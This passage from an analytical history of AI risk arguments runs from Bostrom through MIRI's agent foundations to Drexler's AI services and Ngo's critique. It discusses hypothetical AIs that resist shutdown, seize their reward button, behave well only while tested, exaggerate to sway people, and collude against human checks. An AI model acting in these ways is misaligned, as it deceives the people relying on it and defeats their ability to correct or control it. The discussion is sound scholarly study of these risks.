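Other readers shortened the argument. In 2024 the philosopher David Thorstad named Bostrom as a defender of the "singularity hypothesis", although Bostrom had dropped the word "singularity" because people used it in so many senses. The label still fits his position, since *Superintelligence* argues at length that an intelligence explosion is likely enough to take seriously. *The intelligence explosion revisited (2018)* says that a sub-discipline called AI risk is based on the book's claim that superintelligent machines are a major existential risk. It then questions the philosophical assumptions behind that claim, partly by distinguishing an individual's intelligence from the wider ability to solve problems with tools.

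Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* asserts that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage", whereas Bostrom had made this depend on the length of the takeoff, the gap between rivals and how quickly they could copy one another. The essay is about competition between the United States and China, so the likely ruler is a state, which fits Bostrom's definition of a singleton but not the picture of a single superintelligent agent.

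The book was partly responsible for readers losing its qualifications. The preface also contains a very short version of the argument, in which an unfriendly superintelligence prevents people from replacing it and "Our fate would be sealed." It describes much of the book as a study of a superintelligent agent that has gained a decisive advantage. A reader who remembered only this would have the single-agent picture, even though the chapters on forms of superintelligence and multipolar outcomes describe other possibilities.

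### Growth models of 2025 and 2026

Economists and AI researchers have since written more detailed versions of the takeoff equation. According to Ord, a common form is d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *A* is an AI's ability and *r* is how strongly that ability feeds back into further progress. Bostrom's rising, constant and falling cases correspond to *r* = 0, 1 and 2. If *r* is above 1, ability reaches infinity in a finite time.

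Davidson and colleagues (2026), whose model Ord summarises, use computational efficiency for *A*, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Their model includes two obstacles from the economics of research. Twice as many researchers may find fewer than twice as many ideas, because they duplicate one another's work, and new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. When AI does all the research and the amount of hardware stays fixed, *r* = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and growth is explosive. With the same λ and β = 0.9, *r* is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

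This replaces the vague idea of recalcitrance with quantities that researchers can try to estimate. It also narrows what they are estimating to what Ord calls a "labour explosion", in which the same hardware runs more AI researchers but none of them becomes more intelligent.

Ord's own contribution is to analyze the generation time, his term for how long each round of the feedback loop takes. An AI cannot use an improvement until someone, or the AI itself, has designed, trained and installed it. If each round takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Ability may then grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

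In an example Chalmers gave in 2010, each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. The first takes two years to build its successor, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on. An infinite number of generations would fit into four years because each round is shorter than the last. After ten generations, each round takes less than a day and a half, but the machines are only about 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start.

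Now suppose that computing speed doubles on the same schedule, but no doubling can take less than a month. After four years, speed has risen 64-fold instead of becoming infinite. It then doubles every month, and a year later it is about 262,000 times the original. Ord considers a pattern like this plausible, with growth accelerating while AI takes over the research, settling into a much faster exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and levelling off as it approaches some limit.

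These results make the infinities in the older models look less realistic, but do little to rule out a dangerous lead. A project six months ahead of its rival is about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed. Ord therefore thinks recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

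He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens later. He suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times. These reports would help outsiders estimate how much advantage a six-month lead gives, but outsiders would also need to know how quickly rivals can obtain the leader's methods, which the growth equation leaves out.

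## Agent foundations and the lone agent as a simplifying model, 2012 to 2024

Bostrom had argued that people cannot count on a superintelligent agent to discover good goals by itself, so its makers would have to know how to give it the right goals and make it keep them. From 2013, MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, mainly researched how to do this. Its researchers called this work agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, decide and stay open to correction.

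MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the plan that December, with six supporting papers. In the plan itself, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to ensure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes.

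Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could answer these questions. In a 2002 experiment they cite, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It instead turned tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. They expected a superintelligent machine to find far stranger solutions, so they wanted to understand in advance why a design should work.

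Agent foundations researchers chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. Nobody had a working design for a machine more intelligent than people, so the researchers studied ideal agents on paper.

### Four problems

If a ball is dropped into a box where a complicated chain of ramps and levers sends it to one of two exits, someone who doesn't know the mechanism can give each exit a probability. But ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who knows the mechanism also knows where the ball will come out. A real reasoner may know the whole mechanism and still lack the time to work out which exit the ball will take. This is called logical uncertainty, and an agent faces it whenever it thinks through the consequences of a plan.

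An obvious approach is to give every mathematical statement a probability and update on each new proof, but the probabilities can then swing back and forth forever, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency*. In 2016 Garrabrant and other researchers found a better method, logical induction. It requires only that nobody can keep exploiting the reasoner's probabilities with strategies that are quick to compute. Requiring the reasoner to avoid every losing bet would take unlimited computing.

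Trusting a more intelligent successor is harder. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The AI cannot work out all the successor's actions in advance, because then the successor would not be more intelligent. The AI has to reason in general terms that the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

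The AI cannot prove in general that whatever its successor proves is true, even if both use the same logic. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The AI could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but then the logic would weaken with each generation. This problem comes from the single-agent picture, in which a machine's goals have to survive every round of self-improvement.

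The third problem is how to choose when others can predict the choice. Two identical programs play a game once, without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing. A program that considers only what its choice can cause will defect, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. Its copy does the same, so each gets $1. But because the programs are identical, they always make the same choice, and the only possible results are $3 each or $1 each.

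Now suppose the other program makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time. If the first program can treat its own choice as a guide to the other's, it can expect to earn $2.94 by cooperating and $1.08 by defecting. The unsolved problem is when a program is justified in reasoning this way. Soares and Fallenstein ask, for example, whether the same procedure written in another programming language still counts as a copy.

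The fourth problem is getting an AI to accept correction, which MIRI's researchers call corrigibility. Suppose an AI expects to score 100 if it carries on with its task and 0 if its operators press a shutdown button. It has a reason to stop them. If the designers award it 110 for being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten the operators into doing so. If they award exactly 100, it gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

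Stuart Armstrong proposed this last method under the name "utility indifference". Soares and Fallenstein consider it only a partial solution, because an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to spend even a little effort keeping the button working.

### AIXI and the agent outside the world

Many of these problems started from AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. Yudkowsky (2015) calls it a central example throughout the theory of aligning AI with human values. AIXI works in a loop:

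1. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. A program *q* that is ℓ(*q*) bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so simpler explanations count for more.
2. It discards every program that contradicts what it has observed so far.
3. For each possible action, it works out the total reward it can expect up to some final date, assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way.
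4. It takes the best action, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose only two programs are left, one 10 bits long and the other 12, and AIXI has one more lever to pull. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which correspond to probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. According to the shorter program, lever A gives a reward of 1 and lever B gives 0. According to the longer one, A gives 0 and B gives 6. The expected reward is 0.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so AIXI pulls B.

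Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could run it. It was still useful because Hutter had defined it exactly. With a vaguer design, the designer could always answer an objection by saying they had meant something else. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky calls AIXI a "watershed moment" for the field. AIXI maximises a reward signal, so a sufficiently powerful version would take control of the signal. If its programmers rewarded it by pressing a button, it would get more reward by seizing the button than by finding out what they wanted.

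Demski and Garrabrant, both then at MIRI, criticise the ideal itself. They compare AIXI to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. A real agent is more like Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can change herself or come to harm.

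An agent that reasons about itself can get even a trivial choice wrong. Suppose it can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It finds a proof that taking the $5 brings $5 and taking the $10 brings nothing, so it takes the $5. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is then true in formal logic, because an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. Demski and Garrabrant use Löb's theorem to show that a simple agent of this kind will find the misleading proof if it searches long enough.

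AIXI also has no correct hypothesis about an agent equal to itself, although it can learn about weaker ones. This limitation matters for the single-agent picture. AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could produce, but no computer could run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that the first AIXI therefore does not consider any world containing a second.

MIRI's researchers worked on this difficulty. If two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation finishes. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that answer questions about machines like themselves and give random answers where a definite one would lead to a contradiction. Agents with such a device can reason about one another as they do about anything else. These agents still need unlimited computing power,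 but the work counts against the claim that agent foundations ignored other agents.

Demski and Garrabrant also reconsider the claim that an agent's goals are coherent. A machine that wants to save the world may create a part of itself that only makes money, and that part may propose plans that make money by ruining the world. Training can create such parts by accident, when a search for programs that do well finds one with its own aims. Designers then have to make the agent coherent. Demski and Garrabrant still aimed for "a unified system", a single agent built from trustworthy parts.

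### Start with unlimited computing power

MIRI's researchers had reasons for working with such unrealistic agents. Yudkowsky's argument in *Unbounded analysis* starts with a chess-playing machine that toured in the nineteenth century with a person hidden inside. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe guessed that someone was inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps in arithmetic, don't follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed how a machine could do it in principle, by searching every possible sequence of moves. No real computer could finish that search, and another 47 years passed before a machine beat the world champion, but Shannon had understood what the machine needed to do, which Poe had not.

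Yudkowsky argues that someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. In 2018 he illustrated this with an imaginary world whose engineers can build aircraft but have not discovered Newton's laws. Its researchers study how a cannonball could circle a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere. They don't plan to reach the Moon by cannon, but they think they must be able to explain this simpler orbit before they can aim a rocket there.

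This is a good argument for ignoring the limits of real computers at first, but a much weaker one for studying a single agent, which is a separate simplification. Shannon's search includes every reply the opponent could make. Leaving out the opponent would have simplified the problem, but the resulting method would not have shown how to beat one.

*Unbounded analysis* itself warns against simplifying away the part of a problem that causes the confusion. In its example, an AI decides whether to trust its successor by simulating it exactly. That would require the AI to be larger than the successor, so the solution does not help explain how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor.

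Other agents can be an essential part of a model of AI risk. Suppose two companies can each spend six months testing a new AI. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If only one tests, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. If neither tests, each earns $5 billion, and the public bears the risk of an accident. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. In a model with only one company, this danger disappears because the company can take its time. A model of an orbit can leave out air resistance with little harm, but it needs gravity, and this model needs the rival in the same way.

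A lone agent is a better model for the problem of trusting a successor, because an AI with no rivals would still face that problem. Researchers would therefore need to check whether each danger would remain if only one AI existed.

### Plan for the worst case

Demski and Garrabrant defend attention to extreme cases on different grounds. Developers usually judge a trained system by its average performance, but a system that behaves well only until it can safely stop pretending will make its one mistake where the damage is greatest. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with programs that should print only 1s, where a single 0 would be a catastrophe. If nobody can read the code, testers can only watch the output. To be certain about every program of a given length, they would have to watch for a time that grows with that length faster than any function a computer can calculate.

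That calculation is about arbitrary programs that nobody understands, and engineers who can partly inspect a system face an easier problem. The calculation still explains why MIRI's researchers wanted designs that would be safe even if the AI became extremely capable. A single superintelligence that nobody can stop is the natural test for such a design.

A design that withstands the worst case of one danger should also withstand another danger that strains it in the same way but less severely. An AI that accepts shutdown when nobody could force it to will probably also accept it when rivals could. But rivals may also threaten an AI, which is a different kind of strain that a lone AI never faces. Suppose a rival threatens to destroy a country's power stations unless the AI that runs them hands over control. A perfectly loyal AI might give in to protect the people it serves. Demski and Garrabrant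 list extortion among the open problems for agents in a shared world, but testing a design only against the lone case would not show whether it could resist extortion.

Even for a single machine, studying the most extreme case is not enough to cover the others. Demski and Garrabrant note that a system might be safe if it learned human values exactly but dangerous if it learned them approximately. A design can also depend on two of its parts being about equally capable, and fail when one outgrows the other. They therefore ask designers to check what happens as a system becomes more or less capable, and as the relative capabilities of its parts change.

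When Yudkowsky himself reasoned about worst cases in 2001, he treated a single AI as the easy case. By that standard, worst-case planning does not justify studying only a single AI.

### One safe agent before many

The remaining defence of the lone-agent model is that people must know how to make one AI safe before they can make many safe. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their research concerned problems "faced by almost any sufficiently advanced AI system". In Yudkowsky's story comparing AI to rockets, it makes no practical difference whether Google, the United States or North Korea launches first, because none of them knows how to aim a rocket.

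This is the strongest of the defences, since adding more machines that we cannot control is unlikely to give us control. But it does not always hold, because a group can be safer than any of its members. Banks employ people who might steal, and reduce the risk by requiring two signatures. If each of two employees would independently approve a theft 10 per cent of the time, both would approve it only 1 per cent of the time.

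The arrangement depends on the two failing independently. Two copies of one AI might both approve the theft in the same circumstances, which would leave the risk at 10 per cent. They might also conspire. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, studied programs that can read each other's source code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Some of these programs cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will too, and no opponent can exploit them. Advanced AIs with this ability might cooperate against the people relying on them to check one another.

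The same result also shows how research on one agent's decisions can help with many agents. Governments that distrust each other could use AIs that prove to one another that they will keep an agreement. The governments would have to reveal the code that is really running, and that code would have to be simple enough to prove things about. Large neural networks are too complex for this, so for now it could work only in principle.

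Solving the single-agent problem may be necessary for a safe world, but it is not sufficient. It would not help in a war between two governments whose AIs both obey orders perfectly, because each government would order its AI to defeat the other side. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged a related danger, that operators with total control of a superintelligence would put unprecedented power "into the hands of a small few". They wrote that designers should also serve the common interest, but largely set the question aside.

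### From theory to trained systems

While MIRI worked on ideal agents, the most capable AI systems increasingly came from training neural networks on large amounts of data. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that about half of its research time would go to a second agenda, on the safety of advanced machine learning. MIRI gave the 2014 plan its present title to distinguish the two agendas. Taylor (2016) describes eight areas of the new agenda, many of which already interested other machine learning researchers. One aim was to keep an AI from causing large side effects even when its goal is slightly wrong.

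From 2017 to 2020 MIRI prioritised a third programme, which involved more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale.

The concepts from agent foundations applied more widely than the theorems. In a 2019 paper on "learned optimization", Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the idea that training might produce a system with its own aims, which behaves well only while someone is testing it. This idea applies directly to neural networks. Whether an AI would accept shutdown can also be asked of any system that takes actions. But the theorems are about agents with an explicit utility function or an explicit search for proofs, and engineers cannot simply read either off a trained network.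 MIRI wrote in January 2024 that the field had made little progress compared with what was necessary, "including at MIRI".

An employee, giving a personal opinion, defended the work in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, writing that the agent foundations team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Influence on discussion is a lower standard than the agenda's own goal of explaining why an advanced system would be safe.

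### The change of strategy

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. Its leaders had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AI roughly as general as human intelligence would arrive in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had predicted, which made an international agreement seem less hopeless.

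The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results soon enough. The leadership considered giving the team a different focus or supporting it as an independent group, but decided to part ways. That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend research on the most advanced AI.

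These reasons are about a lack of time. MIRI's leaders did not say that they should have studied many agents instead of one, and they might have continued if they had had several more decades. Their decision is therefore poor evidence that the lone agent was the wrong model, but it does show that researchers who try to solve the idealised problem first can run out of time before they reach the real one.

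Some people disagreed that the research had run its course. In a footnote to the January statement, a MIRI staff member objected that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term, and suggested using the team's experience to develop theory for safety standards. A reader of the statement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and concluded that their lack of success was little evidence of whether it could be solved.

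In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, from August 2024, abramdemski (2024) reported returning to research after a little over a month without a job, despite having no funding yet. Other researchers have continued to work on the problems with AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version that predicts its own actions by the same rules as everything else it observes. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this version would fail. The paper reports both positive and negative results. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proposes a replacement for AIXI in which agents learn about a world that contains other agents like themselves.

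## AI as tools and services, 2012 to 2023

MIRI's researchers wanted to make an ideal agent safe, but Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested avoiding agents where possible. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his main objections was that the institute seemed to ignore the difference between an agent and a tool.

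### A program that only answers

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the user can follow, adjust or ignore. An agent and a tool can both start by calculating which action would score highest, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can replace the action with a report. Nearly all the software he knew of could work this way.

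Other writers had discussed "oracle" AIs that answer questions, but Karnofsky thought they usually imagined an agent locked in a box. His tool would have no goal and therefore no reason to escape or deceive anyone. He considered it much safer than an agent with carefully designed goals. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, so he put the chance of disaster from such an agent above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe.

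Karnofsky also answered the objection that self-improvement requires an agent. He argued that people could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others objected that someone would build an agent anyway to win a race for power. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of safe goals if it slowed them down, so security measures were needed to stop them.

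Yudkowsky replied within a few months that the report was harder to get right than it sounded. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, the full reason for the move is a search through billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may not be able to check that the protein will fold as predicted. The program therefore has to choose what to tell people, and its designers have to decide what counts as a good explanation.

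Suppose an AI adviser reports on a treatment that raises a patient's chance of recovery from 40 to 70 per cent. If it reports honestly, half of patients accept the treatment, and 55 per cent of all patients recover. If it exaggerates, 90 per cent accept, and 67 per cent recover. Designers who train the adviser to maximise recoveries therefore reward it for exaggerating. Although the adviser doesn't treat patients itself, it still affects the world by changing what people believe.

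Drexler later proposed avoiding this problem by training an adviser to find options that would work well if someone chose them, without rewarding it for getting people to choose them. The adviser in the example would then gain nothing by exaggerating. Drexler warned that competition might still favour advisers whose messages are more appealing than true. His proposal also does not help biologists check a protein they cannot understand.

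*Tools want to become agents* describes another way for a tool to lead to an agent. Suppose people ask a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let the AI act. People can refuse, but only if they notice what the plan involves and are willing to accept a worse one.

### Gwern's argument from competition

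Yudkowsky had pointed out that a great deal of software already acts without human approval. A car's stability control activates without waiting for the driver, and trading programs place orders far faster than anyone could review them. The writer Gwern argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions) that competition would push more and more software to work this way.

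Part of the argument is that the faster an AI becomes, the more speed a company gains by removing the human reviewer. Suppose the AI and the reviewer each spend an hour on every decision. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the total time falls from 120 minutes to just under 61, and no further improvement to the AI can bring it below 60. Without the reviewer, the same decision takes 36 seconds.

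People may also stop adding anything useful. In the chess tournaments that Vinge had wanted for teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used computers to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click.

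Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool, and better whenever acting helps. For example, a medical trial that adjusts to its early results can often finish with a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Neural networks also improve when they can select which parts of an image or sentence to focus on.

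This argument uses a very broad meaning of "action". A translation program does not gain a reason to resist shutdown by choosing which word to examine more closely. The economic argument is stronger. It is very strong for high-speed trading, but much weaker for jobs where a mistake can do serious damage and there is time to think. Gwern accepted that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, but expected the pressure to remain.

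### AI research as a set of tasks

Karnofsky and his critics mostly discussed what one advanced program would do with its answers. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) considered how people would develop such programs in the first place. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report, described its core idea as studying the route to general intelligence instead of assuming that a superintelligent agent will appear at some point. Drexler's argument has four steps:

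1. AI research consists of many tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing tests and designing chips. None of them requires a system that can do everything.
2. Better AI can automate these tasks one at a time. By 2017 researchers were already using machine learning to find better designs for neural networks, although people still had to decide which kinds of design to search through.
3. Each task that AI takes over speeds up the rest of the research, so the technology improves faster and faster without any program that rewrites itself.
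4. This research produces a growing range of AI services, including the service of making new services. If nobody has a system for some job, the development services can build one.

Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. He argued that general intelligence is the ability to develop new abilities, and that a collection of development services would have it even if no single system in it did.

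Drexler also separated learning from doing. A person learns by working and keeps the lessons in one brain, but engineers can train an AI in one place and use it in another. In his example, a thousand self-driving cars that send their data to one development centre gather experience a thousand times as fast as a single car. The centre can train a new version, test it and send it to every car. A car that modified itself using only its own journeys would fall behind, and nobody would have tested its latest changes.

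This is a good reason to doubt that self-modification is the natural way to improve AI. It is less clear that development would stay divided into separate tasks, since one system might eventually do most of them better than a collection of separate systems could.

### A cancer drug, from one agent and from services

Drexler compared the two approaches using an example from a paper by Soares, in which a superintelligent system must cure cancer without harming the patient. The system might steal resources, build laboratories across the natural world or kidnap people for experiments, because its goal forbids none of these. Its designers would have to rule out every unacceptable method in advance.

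Drexler pointed out that medical research consists of very different jobs. A research group that used AI services to develop a drug might work like this:

1. A modelling service predicts which protein a tumour depends on.
2. A design service proposes fifty molecules that might block the protein, and stops.
3. Competing services look for faults, such as toxic side effects, and leave five molecules.
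4. A planning service drafts a trial, and another explains to people what it would involve.
5. Funders, regulators and doctors decide whether the trial goes ahead, and patients decide whether to take part.

If the group also needs to predict whether a molecule can reach the brain, and no existing service can do this, the development services build and test a new one. None of the services has the goal of curing cancer. The design service's task is complete once it delivers good molecules, whether or not the trial happens, so kidnapping patients would not help it complete that task.

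The comparison is slightly unfair, because the services work within ordinary hospitals and laws while the agent seems to work alone. Regulators could supervise an agent too, but an agent that cares only about a cure has a reason to evade a regulator who stands in its way, and the design service does not. The planning service is a harder case, especially if people eventually ask it to manage the whole programme.

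### Why services need not act as one agent

According to Drexler, people who discussed AI safety informally often assumed that a group of highly rational AIs would behave like a single agent. He thought the argument for this assumption was extremely weak.

Drexler started with the theorem that economists use to justify utility functions, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising some utility function. Drexler argued that a system can meet these conditions trivially. A system that acts only once cannot contradict itself, and one that values every outcome equally is also consistent. A service can therefore be perfectly rational and extremely intelligent without planning beyond its current task.

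Combining such services does not automatically give them a shared goal. Some may compete for the same job, and others may criticise the competitors' proposals. A client can ask two rivals the same question and compare their answers, which is impossible with only one agent. Drexler added that a service that is a fixed program cannot adjust its behaviour to suit another's purposes, so it cannot negotiate a conspiracy.

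These arguments show that a collection of services need not become one agent, but they don't rule it out. A company's employees also do separate jobs and criticise one another's work, yet the company may still pursue profit relentlessly. Drexler acknowledged the problem. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and wanted researchers to study when connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

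He also kept many other dangers:

- Someone could use the services to build a dangerous agent, such as a system that tries to make as much money as possible.
- Criminals and hostile governments could use them to do harm.
- Companies could offer products that people enjoy but that damage them, as addictive games already do.
- Faster progress could concentrate AI in very few hands and give its owners a decisive strategic advantage.

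Drexler rejected the assumption that a self-improving agent would drive progress, but left open whether one group of people would take control. His main hope for dealing with dangerous agents was that they would arrive late. By then, defenders could have used equally advanced services to prepare, with far more resources than a new agent would have. This requires defenders to prepare in time and agree on whom they are defending against.

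### Would integrated agents win?

Scott Alexander welcomed Drexler's report in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence*, because he thought work on the subject had become more technical and less interesting since Bostrom's 2014 book. But he complained that the report's claims all started to sound the same after a while. Richard Ngo made more detailed objections in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with Drexler.

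Ngo thought AI services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. He doubted that this lead would last, arguing that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually and that weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

Some tasks are hard to divide among separate services. While writing his comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the comments. He granted that an advanced AI might have many parts, but thought people would get worse results if they insisted on parts whose jobs they could understand. Systems that learned a whole task at once were already outperforming systems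 that engineers had divided into parts by hand.

People also use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If a legal service and a medical service both need to understand language, plan and judge what people want, it may be cheaper to build one system that does both. Hanson's comparison with firms supports Drexler, since specialised firms often outperform giant ones, but human specialists already share a general education. Each new AI service might need equivalent general knowledge and skills, either developed separately or taken from a shared source.

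Ngo also expected services to become more like an agent over time. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice, or on how another AI carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then connect the services and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

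Drexler's report accepts that AI would take over decisions that need great speed, such as firing defensive missiles, but gives a reason why leaders might keep control of strategy. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader can choose between them quickly if necessary. American nuclear strategy took decades to develop, yet it provides for an immediate response to an attack. Senior people would therefore lose little by keeping their authority, and would want to keep it.

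Whether this answers Ngo depends on what the leader contributes. A leader who always accepts the first option has authority only in name, and a rival without one saves time and the cost of the salary. A leader who occasionally catches a disastrous plan is worth the delay, but may get worse at catching such plans after years of rarely needing to.

Even if people stay in charge of strategy, something has to choose services and combine them for each new job. Ngo pointed out that this overseer would need broad knowledge, skill in planning and enough time to carry out complicated plans. An overseer with its own goal could use all the other services to pursue it. Drexler could reply that the overseer can also be divided into smaller services, but how well such a division would work is already in dispute.

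Finally, someone may build an agent even if services are good enough for almost everyone. Ngo expected such agents eventually to overtake systems of services, because they would be more efficiently organised and would try harder to improve themselves. He did not expect global coordination to reliably prevent this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a note on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, adds that developers may not have a choice, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven.

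Ngo concluded, less confidently, that technical researchers should still concentrate on agents because they were more dangerous. If agents posed a 50 per cent risk and services a 5 per cent risk, cutting the first by a tenth would remove 5 percentage points, while cutting the second by nine-tenths would remove only 4.5. He added that the conclusion would change if the risks from services were much easier to reduce. The conclusion also depends on these illustrative probabilities, which were themselves in dispute.

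### Drexler's review of his report in 2023

OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler compared most of the report with what had happened. He thought the report's general model fitted well, even though he had not expected anything like language models.

| Claim in 2019 | Drexler's judgement in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI will speed up AI research without any system that modifies itself | Fits so far: language models produce training data and feedback for other models |
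| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | Partly wrong: one general model can translate, summarise and write code, though developers adapt it to particular tasks |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | This has happened, and the predictions can improve |
| General agents offer little that services do not | Still true, but such agents look easier to build than he had thought, and people will probably build them |
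| A general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services | Significantly weaker, though not refuted |
| AI services bring many dangers of their own | More concrete and more urgent |

Language models weakened Drexler's argument about complexity the most. In 2019 he had asked why anyone would train a single system both to drive and to make witty conversation, when separate systems could learn each skill in depth. But language models acquired a wide range of skills by learning to predict text, and developers then adapted them to narrower jobs, which made specialised systems cheaper to build. This supports Ngo's argument that many services would need the same underlying abilities.

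One model can do many jobs without being a single agent. A company can run copies of a language model as a translator for one customer and a programming assistant for another, with separate instructions and no shared memory or goal. The copies may share blind spots, which would make them poor checks on one another, but Drexler thought developers could make them differ enough through further training and different instructions.

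He was less comfortable with how readily language models play characters. A model may have no lasting goals and still act out a character who has them, including one who plans to conquer the world. Gwern had thought the possibility that a tool might contain something like a dangerous agent was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, imitated agents so well.

Drexler was assessing his own work, and in some cases he concluded only that nothing had yet contradicted him. He also skipped twelve of the report's forty sections, mostly because they were too broad or too concerned with the distant future. The skipped sections include those on two of his main disputes with critics, whether leaders would hand strategic decisions to AI and whether defenders could contain a hostile agent.

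Drexler expected the most versatile services in the years ahead to interpret what people want and coordinate other models for them. Such a service would look to users much like a helpful general agent, though he thought its separate parts would make it easier to monitor and correct. It would also do much the same job as the overseer that worried Ngo. Drexler expected the greatest danger to come from people who used AI carelessly, maliciously or to gain power.

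## Many AIs and structural causes of catastrophe, 2016 to 2026

Drexler replaced the single agent with a collection of services. Other writers who doubted the single-agent picture still thought that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they gave two explanations that are often confused. Some imagined several powerful AIs that might fight one another or join forces against people. Others thought that ordinary incentives and institutions could lead to an AI disaster regardless of how many AIs there were or what goals they had.

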